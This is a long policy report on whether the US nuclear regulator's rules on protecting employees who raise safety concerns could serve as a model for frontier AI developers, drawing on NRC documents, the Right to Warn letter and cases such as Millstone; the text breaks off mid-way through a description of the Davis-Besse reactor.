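# Applying nuclear safety-conscious work environment rules to frontier AI developers

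## What is a safety-conscious work environment, and why consider it for AI developers?

A safety-conscious work environment (SCWE) is a workplace where managers encourage staff to raise safety concerns, review each concern promptly, rank it by its importance to safety, resolve it, and tell the person who raised it the outcome. The term comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants and other users of nuclear material. The main source is the NRC's policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), addressed to all the companies it licenses and their contractors.

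Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are not subject to a comparable policy. Some of their current and former staff have asked for measures that resemble parts of it, and one who recently left has cited nuclear plants as a model for how an AI company should run. But nobody seems to have published a developed proposal that explicitly applies the NRC policy to AI. Anyone comparing the two fields has to work from primary documents in both.

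### The NRC and its licensees

No company may lawfully run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. The licence sets conditions on how the company runs and maintains the plant, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke it. The NRC calls the holder a licensee, and in the 1996 statement it also uses the term for companies applying for a licence.

NRC inspectors can look at only a sample of the work at a plant. If a technician finds a valve stuck on a night shift, or signs off a test without doing it, the people on that shift know long before any inspector does. The NRC wrote that the licensee usually has the detailed knowledge of operations and the resources to deal with a concern quickly, and that the licensee bears the primary responsibility for safety. The NRC therefore expects staff normally to take a concern to their employer first, or to the employer and the NRC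 at the same time, and it wants to serve as a "safety valve" when the internal route fails. Employees may still go to the NRC whenever they like, and it warned licensees that it would look closely at any company that punished someone for skipping the internal step.

Most concerns therefore never reach the regulator. The Commission estimated that the industry raised and resolved hundreds of them a day. Many of the people raising them did so as part of their jobs, because NRC rules require licensees to look for their own deficiencies, and companies hire quality assurance, radiation protection and security staff to do it.

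### What the policy asks for

The policy came out of questions about how the NRC dealt with retaliation. In 1993, the Commission set up a team to review the agency's treatment of people who reported problems. One of the team's many recommendations was that the agency state what it expected from employers. The NRC issued a draft in February 1995 and the final policy in May 1996.

The definition begins with encouraging employees to raise concerns, and the Commission meant more by this than an absence of threats. Employees should be free to speak "and feel free". Much of the advice concerns supervisors, who may come to see someone who bypasses them as a "problem employee", or may give the impression during cost-cutting that an expensive concern is unwelcome. The Commission suggested training to address both problems. It also suggested that companies reward ideas for improving safety as well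 as for saving money, and assess for themselves whether their staff feel able to raise concerns.

The company then has to act on the concerns it hears. The Commission recognized that not every concern is important, or even valid, so the definition includes ranking concerns by potential safety significance as well as reviewing them promptly. A plant that treated every report alike would soon overlook the serious ones. For resolving concerns, the policy describes departments that share information openly and look for root causes, and managers who are willing to admit errors.

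Feedback is the easiest part to overlook. The NRC's web page *Safety Conscious Work Environment* describes feedback going to the person who raised the concern and, where appropriate, to other employees. In its policy, the Commission thought that a reporting program's success depended above all on visible management support and on how employees perceived the program, so timely feedback might be a necessary part. An engineer who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored her report.

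The NRC has since made the SCWE part of the broader concept of safety culture, meaning the values and habits that determine how an organisation weighs safety against competing goals. In 2011 it listed an environment for raising concerns as one of the traits of a good safety culture.

### A ban, a channel and a workplace

Discussions of whistleblowing often conflate a ban on punishing an individual for raising a concern, a channel for reports, and a duty to keep the whole workplace open to concerns. The nuclear documents distinguish between them, which is worth doing for AI too.

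NRC regulations forbid licensees and their contractors to discriminate against an employee for protected activity, such as reporting a hazard to a manager or to the agency. If they do, the Department of Labor can give the employee a personal remedy, while the NRC acts against the company and obtains nothing for the individual. An employee who has reported a hazard can still lose her job for unrelated misconduct.

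A channel is a way to report a concern. The Commission listed several that licensees had tried, including an open-door policy, an ombudsman, and an employee concerns program, which receives concerns outside the normal chain of command. It thought independence, resources and the option of anonymity could affect whether a channel worked. It left each licensee to decide whether to set one up, based on its size, hazards and history of allegations.

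The workplace duty covers everyone, including people who have never reported anything. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for good reasons a month after she reported a fault. The company has not broken the ban on retaliation, and its hotline may work perfectly, but her colleagues have seen someone speak up and then lose her job. They may then keep quiet about their own concerns, which the NRC calls a chilling effect. For such cases, the Commission suggested that management tell other employees, as far as privacy allows, that it had reviewed the dismissal, why it was not retaliation, and that it still wanted to hear concerns. The Commission also described a voluntary "holding period", in which the company maintains the pay and benefits of an employee who alleges retaliation until the dispute is resolved. The stated purpose was to avoid discouraging other employees from raising concerns.

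Some people who commented on the 1995 draft argued that the NRC would not need a policy on the work environment if it used its existing powers against employers who retaliate. This is a fair objection, and a version of it applies to AI, where a legislator might reasonably prefer one enforceable ban to a statement of good intentions. The Commission went ahead anyway, although it framed the policy as an expectation and said it imposed no new requirement. The best argument for the policy is that a ban on retaliation applies only after someone has been retaliated against. An employee who keeps quiet because of what happened to someone else has not been punished and has no complaint to file, so the hazard she noticed remains.

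### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), an open letter dated 4 June 2024, is the closest thing to a request for such a regime from inside the AI industry. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked for either company. All four signatories then employed at OpenAI stayed anonymous. People have various reasons for withholding their names, but this is roughly the pattern one would expect if staff were afraid. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

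The letter appeared just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, left the company. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, it also came a week after OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own board members. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and that the company backed down after press coverage.

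The four principles, in substance, are these:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by getting in the way of vested economic benefits.
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with its board, with regulators, and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
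3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

On the fourth, the signatories concede that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before going public. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go public.

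The principles cover all three things distinguished above. The first and fourth are bans, the second is a channel, and the third calls for a kind of workplace. But none of the four obliges the company to review a concern, rank it, resolve it or reply to the person who raised it, so a developer could follow them all without reading a single report. The NRC's definition sets a much higher standard for how concerns are handled.

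The letter goes further than the nuclear policy by including the public among those with whom employees can raise concerns. The 1996 statement covers only concerns raised with management or the NRC. The signatories wanted the public included because they saw no equivalent of the NRC for AI. AI companies, they wrote, hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, and have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. Without effective oversight, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". The NRC made the same observation about its licensees' knowledge, but concluded that staff should normally start with the company, because the company knows the plant and a regulator oversees it.

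They also explained that existing law did not help them, because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. A nuclear worker can often point to a rule that the plant has broken, but an AI researcher who believes that a model could help someone attack a power grid may have no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues add that a federal statute does protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, even when no law has been broken, but that it covers only government employees. Protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and generally don't cover warnings about AI safety.

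### Robinson's essay

In October 2026 another departing OpenAI employee, David Robinson, made the nuclear comparison outright. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal scheme for assessing risks from its most advanced models.

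David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this had worked well for chatbots but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy, like that at commercial airports and nuclear power stations. If a mechanic has slept badly and checks the wrong box before a flight, other safeguards are there to prevent a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* includes his argument that AI companies have much less of this protection, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown. OpenAI responded, according to Mint's *‘No place to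 grow artificial minds’*, that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

This is an argument for layers of protection, so that when one safeguard fails, another catches the error. Speaking up is a separate issue because it concerns how anyone finds out that a safeguard has failed or was never there. A plant could have three backup pumps and a staff too frightened to report that two of them leak. According to Mint, Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and he wanted new science on making models choose safely to come before much more capable systems. Neither request concerns reporting channels or retaliation. He also wasn't mainly asking for regulation, despite Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power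 plants*. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as writing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". He did tell his radio interviewer, however, that government could make redundancy an expectation. According to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*, he has acknowledged that he is still working out how his approach would work in practice.

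The essay does not call for an SCWE, but it helps the case for one indirectly. Safety layers wear away, and the people who work with them every day are usually the first to notice that a second check has become a formality. Robinson's reason for leaving is also suggestive. According to Tom's Hardware, he felt he should have stayed and fought to change thinking from within, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. That is not an allegation of retaliation. If his account is right, the problem seems to lie more in the later parts of the NRC's definition, which require someone to take up a concern and deal with it.

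### Where the comparison strains

Three differences between a reactor operator and an AI developer make it doubtful that the nuclear rules can be applied to AI unchanged. The most obvious is that the NRC addresses its expectations to companies that cannot operate without its licence, while a frontier developer in the United States needs no licence to train a model. The Straits Times reported that after a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, leading AI executives committed themselves to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules.

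Trade secrets are another difficulty. The Right to Warn letter includes a proviso to protect them in its third principle, whereas the 1996 nuclear policy has no such proviso. The proviso may be hard to apply, because a researcher who wants to explain why a model is dangerous may have to describe how the company trained it, and competitors could use that information.

Finally, the hazards of AI are less clearly defined than those of nuclear power. The NRC defined a concern by its own jurisdiction, which covers operations, releases of radiation, radiation protection, safeguards and other matters connected with the activities it regulates. The risks in the AI letter range from entrenched inequality and manipulation to human extinction. Robinson complained that the industry had not even managed to define alignment, its word for training AI to respect human values. If an engineer's employer has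 no settled definition of alignment, she will struggle to show that a model is misaligned, and her manager will have no agreed scale for ranking her concern by safety significance.

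## Which parts of the nuclear regime bind, and how are they enforced?

The NRC can punish a company for dismissing an engineer who reported a fault, but it has no rule that lets it punish a company simply because engineers are too frightened to report faults. Much of what the agency does about work environments tries to compensate for the lack of such a rule. Anyone who wants to copy the regime for AI therefore needs to know which parts of it are law.

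The binding law consists mainly of two bans on retaliation. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act gives employees a remedy through the Labor Department, and 10 CFR 50.7, the NRC's regulation for reactors, allows the NRC to act against the company. Neither mentions a safety-conscious work environment. That concept comes from the NRC's 1996 policy statement and 2005 guidance, and failing to meet those alone does not break the law.

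### A claim under Section 211

Congress passed the first version in 1978 and has strengthened it twice. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* section, employees originally had 30 days to complain, and the list of protected acts covered only official proceedings and other action to carry out the purposes of the nuclear statutes. In 1992 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and added three protected acts: telling the employer about an alleged violation, refusing to take part in one, and testifying before Congress or at a government proceeding about the nuclear statutes. So for 14 years the text did not expressly protect going to the company first, which is the step the NRC most wants staff to take.

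Suppose a technician tells her supervisor in March that the plant has skipped a required test, and in May the company demotes her. She has 180 days to file a complaint, counted from when the company has both made the decision and told her. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions* (2011) sets out the rest of the procedure. She can complain orally, in any language, and someone else can complain for her. Employers must display a notice explaining these rights. If hers did not, the deadline does not count against her unless the company shows that she knew her rights anyway.

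The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) receives the complaint and sends a copy to the NRC. OSHA will investigate only if the technician alleges facts that support four claims: she did something the law protects, the company knew or suspected that she had, the company then harmed her, and the circumstances suggest that her protected act contributed to the harm. A demotion soon after her report can be enough to support the last claim. The company has 20 days to respond. It can stop the investigation at this stage only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her anyway.

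The same division of the burden of proof applies when the case reaches a judge. The technician must show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the demotion, though it need not have been the main reason. If she does, the company loses unless it proves, again by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have demoted her without the report. A written plan from January to abolish her post might be enough, but a supervisor's recollection that her work had been slipping probably would not be.

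These tests favour the employee more than many others do. The same regulations cover complaints under six environmental laws, where an employee has 30 days to file, must show that her report was a "motivating factor", and can lose if the employer's innocent explanation is merely more likely than not. The burden of proof matters because employers rarely write down that they are retaliating, and when the evidence is circumstantial, whoever carries the heavier burden will often lose. Taylor (1996), then the NRC's executive director for operations, observed in *Policy Statement, "Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety and Compliance Concerns"* that the outcome of retaliation investigations almost always depends on circumstantial evidence.

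If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the technician, it can order the company to reinstate her with back pay, compensate her for other losses, and pay her legal costs. This is supposed to take 30 days. Either side then has another 30 days to object, and an objection suspends the whole order, so she remains out of her old job while an administrative law judge hears the case from the beginning.

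NRC staff thought this delay was also bad for everyone else at the plant. *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (Callan, 1997) reported that the staff had drafted legislation to make reinstatement effective as soon as the Labor Department's first investigation found retaliation. As of June 2026, the regulations still let the company suspend the first order by objecting.

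The judge's order is stronger because, if the technician wins at the hearing, the company must reinstate her immediately, even if it appeals to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, although it can hold back the compensatory damages. The Board can suspend reinstatement only in exceptional circumstances. Whoever loses before the Board has 60 days to go to a federal court of appeals. If the department has issued no final decision a year after the complaint, and the delay is not due to the technician's bad faith, she can take the case to a federal district court, which considers it afresh. Congress added this option in 2005.

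The department cannot award exemplary (punitive) damages in a nuclear case, though it can under two of the environmental laws. A company found to have retaliated therefore owes the employee roughly what she lost, plus costs. If it defies the order, the department can sue and the court can add exemplary damages. The basic remedy does little to deter large employers, including frontier AI developers, although unvested equity could make some of the developers' staff expensive to compensate.

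Section 211 has a provision worth copying. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the person who reported it has a retaliation case pending. If her case fails, the NRC may not treat that as evidence about whether the hazard exists, since a company can have good reason to demote someone whose safety report is correct.

### What the NRC can do to the company and its managers

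The NRC's own ban on retaliation rests on the Atomic Energy Act and applies whether or not the employee seeks a remedy. Section 50.7 covers reactors, and eleven other parts of the agency's regulations contain similar bans for other kinds of licence and activity. An employer breaks them if it acts against someone even partly because of protected activity. The regulations also restrict what employment agreements may forbid. Under one such rule, reproduced on FindLaw's *Employee protection* page, no settlement of a Section 211 complaint may discourage an employee from giving information to the NRC.

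Under its 1996 policy statement, the NRC may open an investigation while the Labor Department is pursuing the same matter, depending on how strong and how important the case looks compared with its other investigations. The company may therefore still have to answer to the NRC even if the employee settles.

Licensees also remain responsible when they contract out work. If a contractor retaliates against one of its workers, the NRC considers action against both companies. It looks at how closely the licensee supervised the contractor, whether the licensee could have prevented the retaliation, and what the licensee did when it learned of the allegation. This would matter for AI developers, who also rely on outside firms for some of their testing.

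Managers can face consequences personally. Taylor explained that when the NRC proves discrimination, it normally considers action against the responsible supervisors under a separate rule on deliberate misconduct. He added that the agency should use this power judiciously, and that a finding against the company does not always justify one against the supervisor. In one case the NRC barred a senior manager from licensed activities for five years for taking part in intimidating an employee who had raised a safety concern. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows reactor safety, complained that the agency had announced this only in a press release. The group pointed out that companies train their staff on the NRC's formal information notices, not on press releases. Callan promised to make better use of the notices.

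When the NRC was writing these policies, the statutory maximum fine for a discrimination violation was $100,000. An idle reactor could easily cost its owner more than that in a day. A review team recommended raising the maximum to $500,000, but a later review of the whole enforcement program concluded that the NRC did not need an increase. When deciding on a penalty, the NRC considers how the company has treated the employee and whether it has tried to reassure her colleagues, which gives management a reason to address the harm before the agency decides.

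All of these powers, however, apply only once somebody has been punished.

### Why the work environment never became a requirement

In February 1997 the NRC asked for public comment on whether to close that gap. It cited industry-wide data on allegations and a review group's findings on the Millstone plant in Connecticut, which together suggested that some licensees were not following the policy statement issued nine months earlier.

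The agency was considering three legal forms for a new approach: a regulation, a change to its enforcement policy, or another policy statement. It published draft text that could serve for any of them. The text turned the NRC's definition of an SCWE into a duty that licensees "shall establish and maintain". It then listed signs that an environment might be getting worse, such as:

- findings by the Labor Department or the NRC that managers had retaliated, especially senior ones;
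- a rise in complaints to the NRC of harassment and intimidation;
- a rise in technical allegations to the NRC while staff were making less use of the company's own channels;
- missing feedback, breaches of confidentiality or weak follow-up in the company's employee concerns program;
- cost-cutting at the expense of safety.

The third test compares how many reports staff make to the regulator with how many they make to their employer. A high number of reports to the regulator could mean either a dangerous plant or a conscientious workforce. But if staff are reporting more to the regulator and less to their employer, they have probably stopped trusting the employer. To use this test, an AI regulator would need an outside body that receives reports and access to the company's internal counts.

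The NRC did not intend any one sign to be decisive. It called the evaluation of a work environment "highly subjective" and said that each piece of data could be misleading on its own. It also warned against relying on a good operating record for reassurance, because performance might not decline until some time after people stop speaking up.

If the executive director decided that a licensee had failed, the NRC could order it to set up an employee concerns program, commission an independent survey with follow-ups, or establish an independent oversight group. It could also make the 1996 statement's voluntary "holding period" compulsory. The company would then have to keep paying the employee until two weeks after it had investigated and given her its decision, so that she had time to file with the Labor Department. If she filed, her pay would continue until the department's first finding,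 and she would keep the money even if she lost. Licensees with healthy environments would face none of these orders, although the NRC also asked about an alternative that would require every licensee to have a holding period policy and conduct regular surveys.

The proposal drew 31 comments. Callan's list classifies 18 as coming from reactor operators and one as coming from a union. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called the proposal an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". It objected that the NRC's judgments would be subjective, that a mistaken judgment could damage morale and persuade workers that management had treated them unfairly, and that the agency had no authority to impose a holding period. It also thought that guaranteed pay would encourage baseless complaints and discourage early settlements.

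The point about subjectivity is good, since the NRC had made it too. A regulator that punishes a company for its work environment has to defend the finding before a judge. The point about morale is weaker, because it applies to any adverse finding that turns out to be wrong.

The proposal, which the regulator dropped, had opponents outside the industry too. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it because it thought the 1996 statement and rigorous, consistent enforcement of the existing rules would be enough. Illinois's nuclear safety department preferred something less formal than a rule. Local 97 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supported the proposal and considered the existing regulations inadequate. Cheney & Associates doubted that it differed much from earlier strategies, which it said had failed because neither the government nor the company concerned had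 respected them.

The Commission dropped the idea in early 1998. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998) gives two main reasons, that the Commission needed flexibility to fit its response to each case and that it already had enough requirements and powers. The Commission rejected a compulsory holding period because it might cause legal problems and employees might abuse it, but still recommended a voluntary one.

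The appeal to flexibility is not very convincing. Under the draft, the NRC "may" require action, and the list of actions was open-ended, so the agency would have given up little discretion. The second reason is stronger, because the NRC had recently ordered independent oversight at Millstone without any such rule. Taylor had also argued, the year before the proposal, that a good environment must grow from within each company and that prescriptive requirements cannot produce it. That may well be true, but the draft prescribed particular measures only for companies that had already failed to produce a good environment themselves.

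The NRC gave up a general duty that it could have cited before anyone had suffered retaliation. Callan acknowledged in a footnote that an SCWE "is not an enforceable requirement" and that the NRC can enforce only against the results when one fails. Those results include retaliation and a plant's failure to identify and correct conditions that harm quality, which violates a separate NRC regulation. If staff are too afraid to report a defect, the agency can take action over the defect.

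The Commission kept looking for warning signs. NRC (1998) records that every commissioner voted for the withdrawal and that one, Nils Diaz, also wanted to end the search and spend the resources on more urgent licensing work. The majority disagreed. According to the NRC's *Voting Summary* (1998), Diaz proposed that August that the agency stop assessing work environments independently, and the other two commissioners again disagreed.

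A narrower proposal also failed. In 1999 a petitioner asked for a rule on SCWE training for managers, and the NRC denied the petition in 2004. In 2005 the NRC issued Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18, *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment*, which covers encouraging staff to speak up, training, employee concerns programs, surveys and other ways of measuring the environment, contractors, and preventing retaliation. Companies did not have to reply to the guidance or act on it, and the NRC said its inspectors would not use the new material to assess them. The NRC said it expected all licensees and contractors to maintain an SCWE, "although not required by regulation".

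In the same document, nine years after the policy statement, the NRC reported that it continued to see weaknesses at every type of facility it regulated. This is some evidence that stating an expectation had not been enough. It doesn't prove that a rule would have worked better, since nobody knows how the facilities would have done under one.

### From a question to a closed plant

The NRC therefore works on a poor environment with tools that it holds for other purposes. When it withdrew the 1997 proposal it listed several of them without ranking them, and it chooses among them case by case. Arranged roughly from lightest to heaviest, and with one addition from the Millstone case at the end, they are:

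1. **A request for information.** The NRC can call managers to a meeting or ask them what is going on. In its formal version, a demand for information, the company must answer under oath.
2. **A chilling effect letter.** The NRC tells the company that its staff may be afraid to speak and asks what it will do about it.
3. **An inspection finding.** Extra inspections or investigations may turn up a violation, either retaliation or a failure to find and fix problems.
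4. **A civil penalty.** The NRC fines the company for the violation.
5. **An order.** A confirmatory order makes binding the steps that a company has agreed to take. The NRC can also impose an order without agreement, on a company or on an individual.
6. **Refusal to allow restart.** If a plant is already shut, the NRC can keep it shut until the company has satisfied it.

The agency can combine these steps or skip some of them. Its letter of 5 March 2001 to the chancellor of the University of Missouri-Columbia, which runs a research reactor, combined the first two.

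A senior research scientist at the reactor alleged that management had discriminated against him or her for raising safety concerns, and someone else alleged anonymously that management was creating a chilling effect. After investigating for about five months, the NRC (2001) did not substantiate the scientist's allegation and identified no violation of its requirements. It did substantiate the anonymous allegation, finding that reactor staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with management because they feared retaliation.

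The NRC went beyond enforcing a simple ban on retaliation and gave the university 60 days to reply under oath. The university had to assess how free its reactor staff felt to report problems, and whether the corrective measures it had taken after an earlier episode were still working. In that episode, in 1994, the NRC had cited the reactor for two violations of Section 50.7, involving two employees. The new findings raised doubts about whether the 1994 measures had lasting effect. The NRC suggested that people from outside the reactor could do the assessment, said that it would publish the reply, and asked the university to present the results at a public meeting.

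In the letter, the agency wrote that licensees "must promote" an SCWE, stronger language than it used in the guidance four years later. It could not have fined the university for failing to do so, but it could compel a sworn answer, and among the powers it cited was section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which deals with revoking licences. So a regulator can make a binding demand based on an expectation that is not law, as long as it also controls the licence. The letter is weaker evidence that such demands change anything, because the university had already been through one round of corrective action, and six years later its staff were afraid again.

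### Millstone

Millstone, a Connecticut site with three reactors run by Northeast Utilities, came under the heaviest pressure. An engineer there had objected for years to how crews refuelled the oldest reactor. They moved the entire core of hot fuel into the storage pool at once, which the plant's licensing documents did not allow. His complaints and others drew the NRC's attention to wider problems in how the plant complied with its licence and how managers treated people who raised concerns. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service.

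The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) attributes severe safety problems at Millstone and at Davis-Besse in Ohio to managers who ignored workers or retaliated against them. The group campaigns on the subject, so it has an interest in that reading. But the NRC drew a similar lesson in its 1997 proposal, citing the Millstone review group. It wrote that once a belief in retaliation has spread through a workforce, managers find it exceedingly difficult to get employees to help fix the problem, to change their minds about the risk of speaking, or to regain their trust. A company can't fix this just by announcing that things have changed, because the staff have no reason to believe it.

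On 24 October 1996 the NRC issued an order to address this problem. It required the company to produce a plan for handling safety issues raised by employees and preventing retaliation against those who raised them. The company also had to hire an independent third party, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan. Oversight would continue until the company had shown by its performance that it had corrected the conditions that led to the order.

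Little Harbor Consultants, the firm that took on the job, interviewed staff, examined how the company handled their concerns, and reported on progress to both the company and the NRC, much of it in public meetings. This gave the NRC a source of information other than management, and gave employees someone to talk to who did not report to their supervisors, although the company paid the firm.

Restart required a Commission vote. Besides repairing equipment and bringing the plant back into line with its licence, the company had to persuade the NRC that staff would now raise concerns and that managers would deal with them properly. The Commission approved the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998, more than two years after it shut down. Unit 2 followed in 1999, and Unit 1 never restarted.

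The Millstone case supports the NRC's claim that it could act without a rule on work environments, but conditions there were unusually favourable. The reactors were already shut for other reasons and every month of delay cost the company money, so the NRC only had to withhold permission to restart. It had no comparable leverage over a plant that was running well but whose staff were becoming afraid to raise concerns, which was the situation the 1997 proposal was meant to address. American AI developers need no licence, so even the limited leverage the NRC had at Millstone would need another source.

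## How well has the nuclear regime protected people who speak up?

In January 1994, a review team set up by the NRC concluded that the NRC and Labor Department processes did not sufficiently protect employees who reported problems, partly because of how those processes were structured. Both agencies have since fixed some of the faults. It is much harder to establish whether nuclear workers now run less risk when they speak up, largely because the NRC chose not to measure that risk.

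### What the reviews of the 1990s found

NRC (1994) objected to the word "protection" because many employees assumed the government would defend them if their employer retaliated against them for reporting a hazard. The law made retaliation illegal but left the employee to prove it, which could mean years of expensive litigation. Even when Labor Department investigators found in the employee's favour, they would not defend their finding before the judge. The report also noted that if the NRC described this process accurately in its notices to workers, fewer of them might use it.

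The NRC's inspector general had been just as critical, finding in 1993 that the agency mostly reacted to allegations of retaliation and assessed a plant's work environment only after something had gone seriously wrong, according to GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors. People who had taken concerns to the NRC feared that it would reveal their identities, complained that they heard too little about what was happening, and disliked its practice of referring concerns back to the company to investigate (NRC, 1999).

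Cases could also take years. The Labor Department's inspector general described the office that prepared the department's final decisions as a "burial ground". In 1993 the 26 oldest cases in that office had been there for an average of seven and a half years. GAO measured each stage for cases that closed between October 1993 and June 1996. The first investigation took 128 days on average, against a legal limit of 30, and investigators met the limit in only 16% of cases. Judges took another 271 days. The final decision took 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, but the department had cut this to 1.3 years by fiscal 1996.

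During this time an employee might be out of work and paying a lawyer. The delays also helped some employers. The government has five years from a violation to impose a fine, and the Labor Department sometimes took so long to find retaliation that the NRC could no longer impose one.

These averages are 30 years old, and some of their causes are gone. The Labor Department cleared its backlog, and by December 1996 a typical case spent about four months at the final stage. The NRC used to wait for the Labor Department before doing much itself, but since October 1993 it has evaluated every discrimination complaint independently. Its investigators now seem to work fairly quickly. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Office of Investigations FY 2024 Annual Report Shows Whistleblower Allegations* (2025) reports that they reached a conclusion in 48 investigations of deliberate wrongdoing of all kinds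 in fiscal year 2024, each within 12 months.

### How complaints turn out

Few workers who file retaliation complaints win outright. Of the 196 complaints that reactor workers filed with the Labor Department from 1990 to 1992, 76 (39%) had been settled or decided for the employee at the latest stage they reached. The NRC's own investigators found retaliation even less often. In fiscal 1996, they closed 106 discrimination cases and found no discrimination in 96, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997).

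For recent years, OSHA publishes the outcome of its investigations under each whistleblower law. Adding up fiscal years 2018 to 2023 gives these totals:

| Outcome at OSHA | Nuclear law (Section 211) | All whistleblower laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 2 (1%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 43 (27%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 91 (57%) | 10,808 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 17 (11%) | 3,097 (16%) |
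| Moved to federal court | 6 (4%) | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 159 | 19,003 |

Nuclear workers did about as well as other workers, which is a little surprising given their comparatively light burden of proof. The burden may matter mainly at a hearing, and these figures cover only the stages before one. They still suggest that an AI law with an equally generous test would not, by itself, lead to many findings for employees.

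Nuclear employers may retaliate more often than the two upheld complaints suggest. Employers who expect to lose have a strong reason to settle, so the complaints that investigators decide are probably weaker than average. Industry officials told GAO that they increasingly settled disputes early, or before anyone outside the plant heard of them. But employers also settle weak claims to save money, so a settlement doesn't prove retaliation.

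The same officials mostly believed that few allegations were legitimate, and that some employees made them to avoid a layoff or a bad appraisal. Employees must sometimes do this, but neither the officials nor the Nuclear Energy Institute had data on how often, and the institute doubted that anyone could collect it.

The number of complaints is also hard to interpret. New nuclear complaints to OSHA fell from 31 in fiscal 2018 to 13 in fiscal 2023, while complaints under all the whistleblower laws it enforces rose slightly. Employers may have improved, or workers may have given up on the process. The 1994 review team faced the same problem when a badly run plant produced few allegations. Some people thought the two facts were unrelated, some thought the staff had stopped caring, and others thought managers had frightened the staff into silence.

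The Saint Lucie plant in Florida shows how much a count of retaliation claims can miss. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*, almost a quarter of the concerns about chilling effects that the agency received that year came from this plant, and the agency substantiated allegations of a chilled work environment in the operations department, where operators were reluctant to speak up. Yet the plant does not appear in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which lists the retaliation allegations from January 2022 to June 2026 that had enough initial support to pursue.

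The 1994 team recommended that the NRC develop a survey to find out whether workers were afraid to speak up, and commissioned a research centre, Battelle, to work out how. NRC staff advised against the survey that November because of its cost, and because they expected the team's other reforms to provide the information. GAO found in 1997 that the NRC still lacked this information. The NRC could not rely on its inspectors for it either, since the group that reviewed Millstone had concluded that inspectors generally understated the chilling effect at plants.

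The NRC had more than 100 reactors and thousands of smaller licensees to consider, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. An AI regulator could survey staff at all of them every year from the start, which would give it a baseline the NRC never had. The surveys would still have limits, since frightened staff may not answer honestly.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, was subject to the NRC's policy and had a system for reporting problems. Its operator, FirstEnergy, still ran it for years while acid ate a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

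The reactor's lid, called the head, is a dome of carbon steel more than six inches thick. Metal tubes pass through it so that operators can move the control rods. The water inside the reactor contains boric acid, which does little harm to the stainless steel lining but corrodes carbon steel if it leaks out and becomes concentrated. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes during a refuelling shutdown found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid. The acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only the lining, well under half an inch thick, to hold in the high-pressure water.

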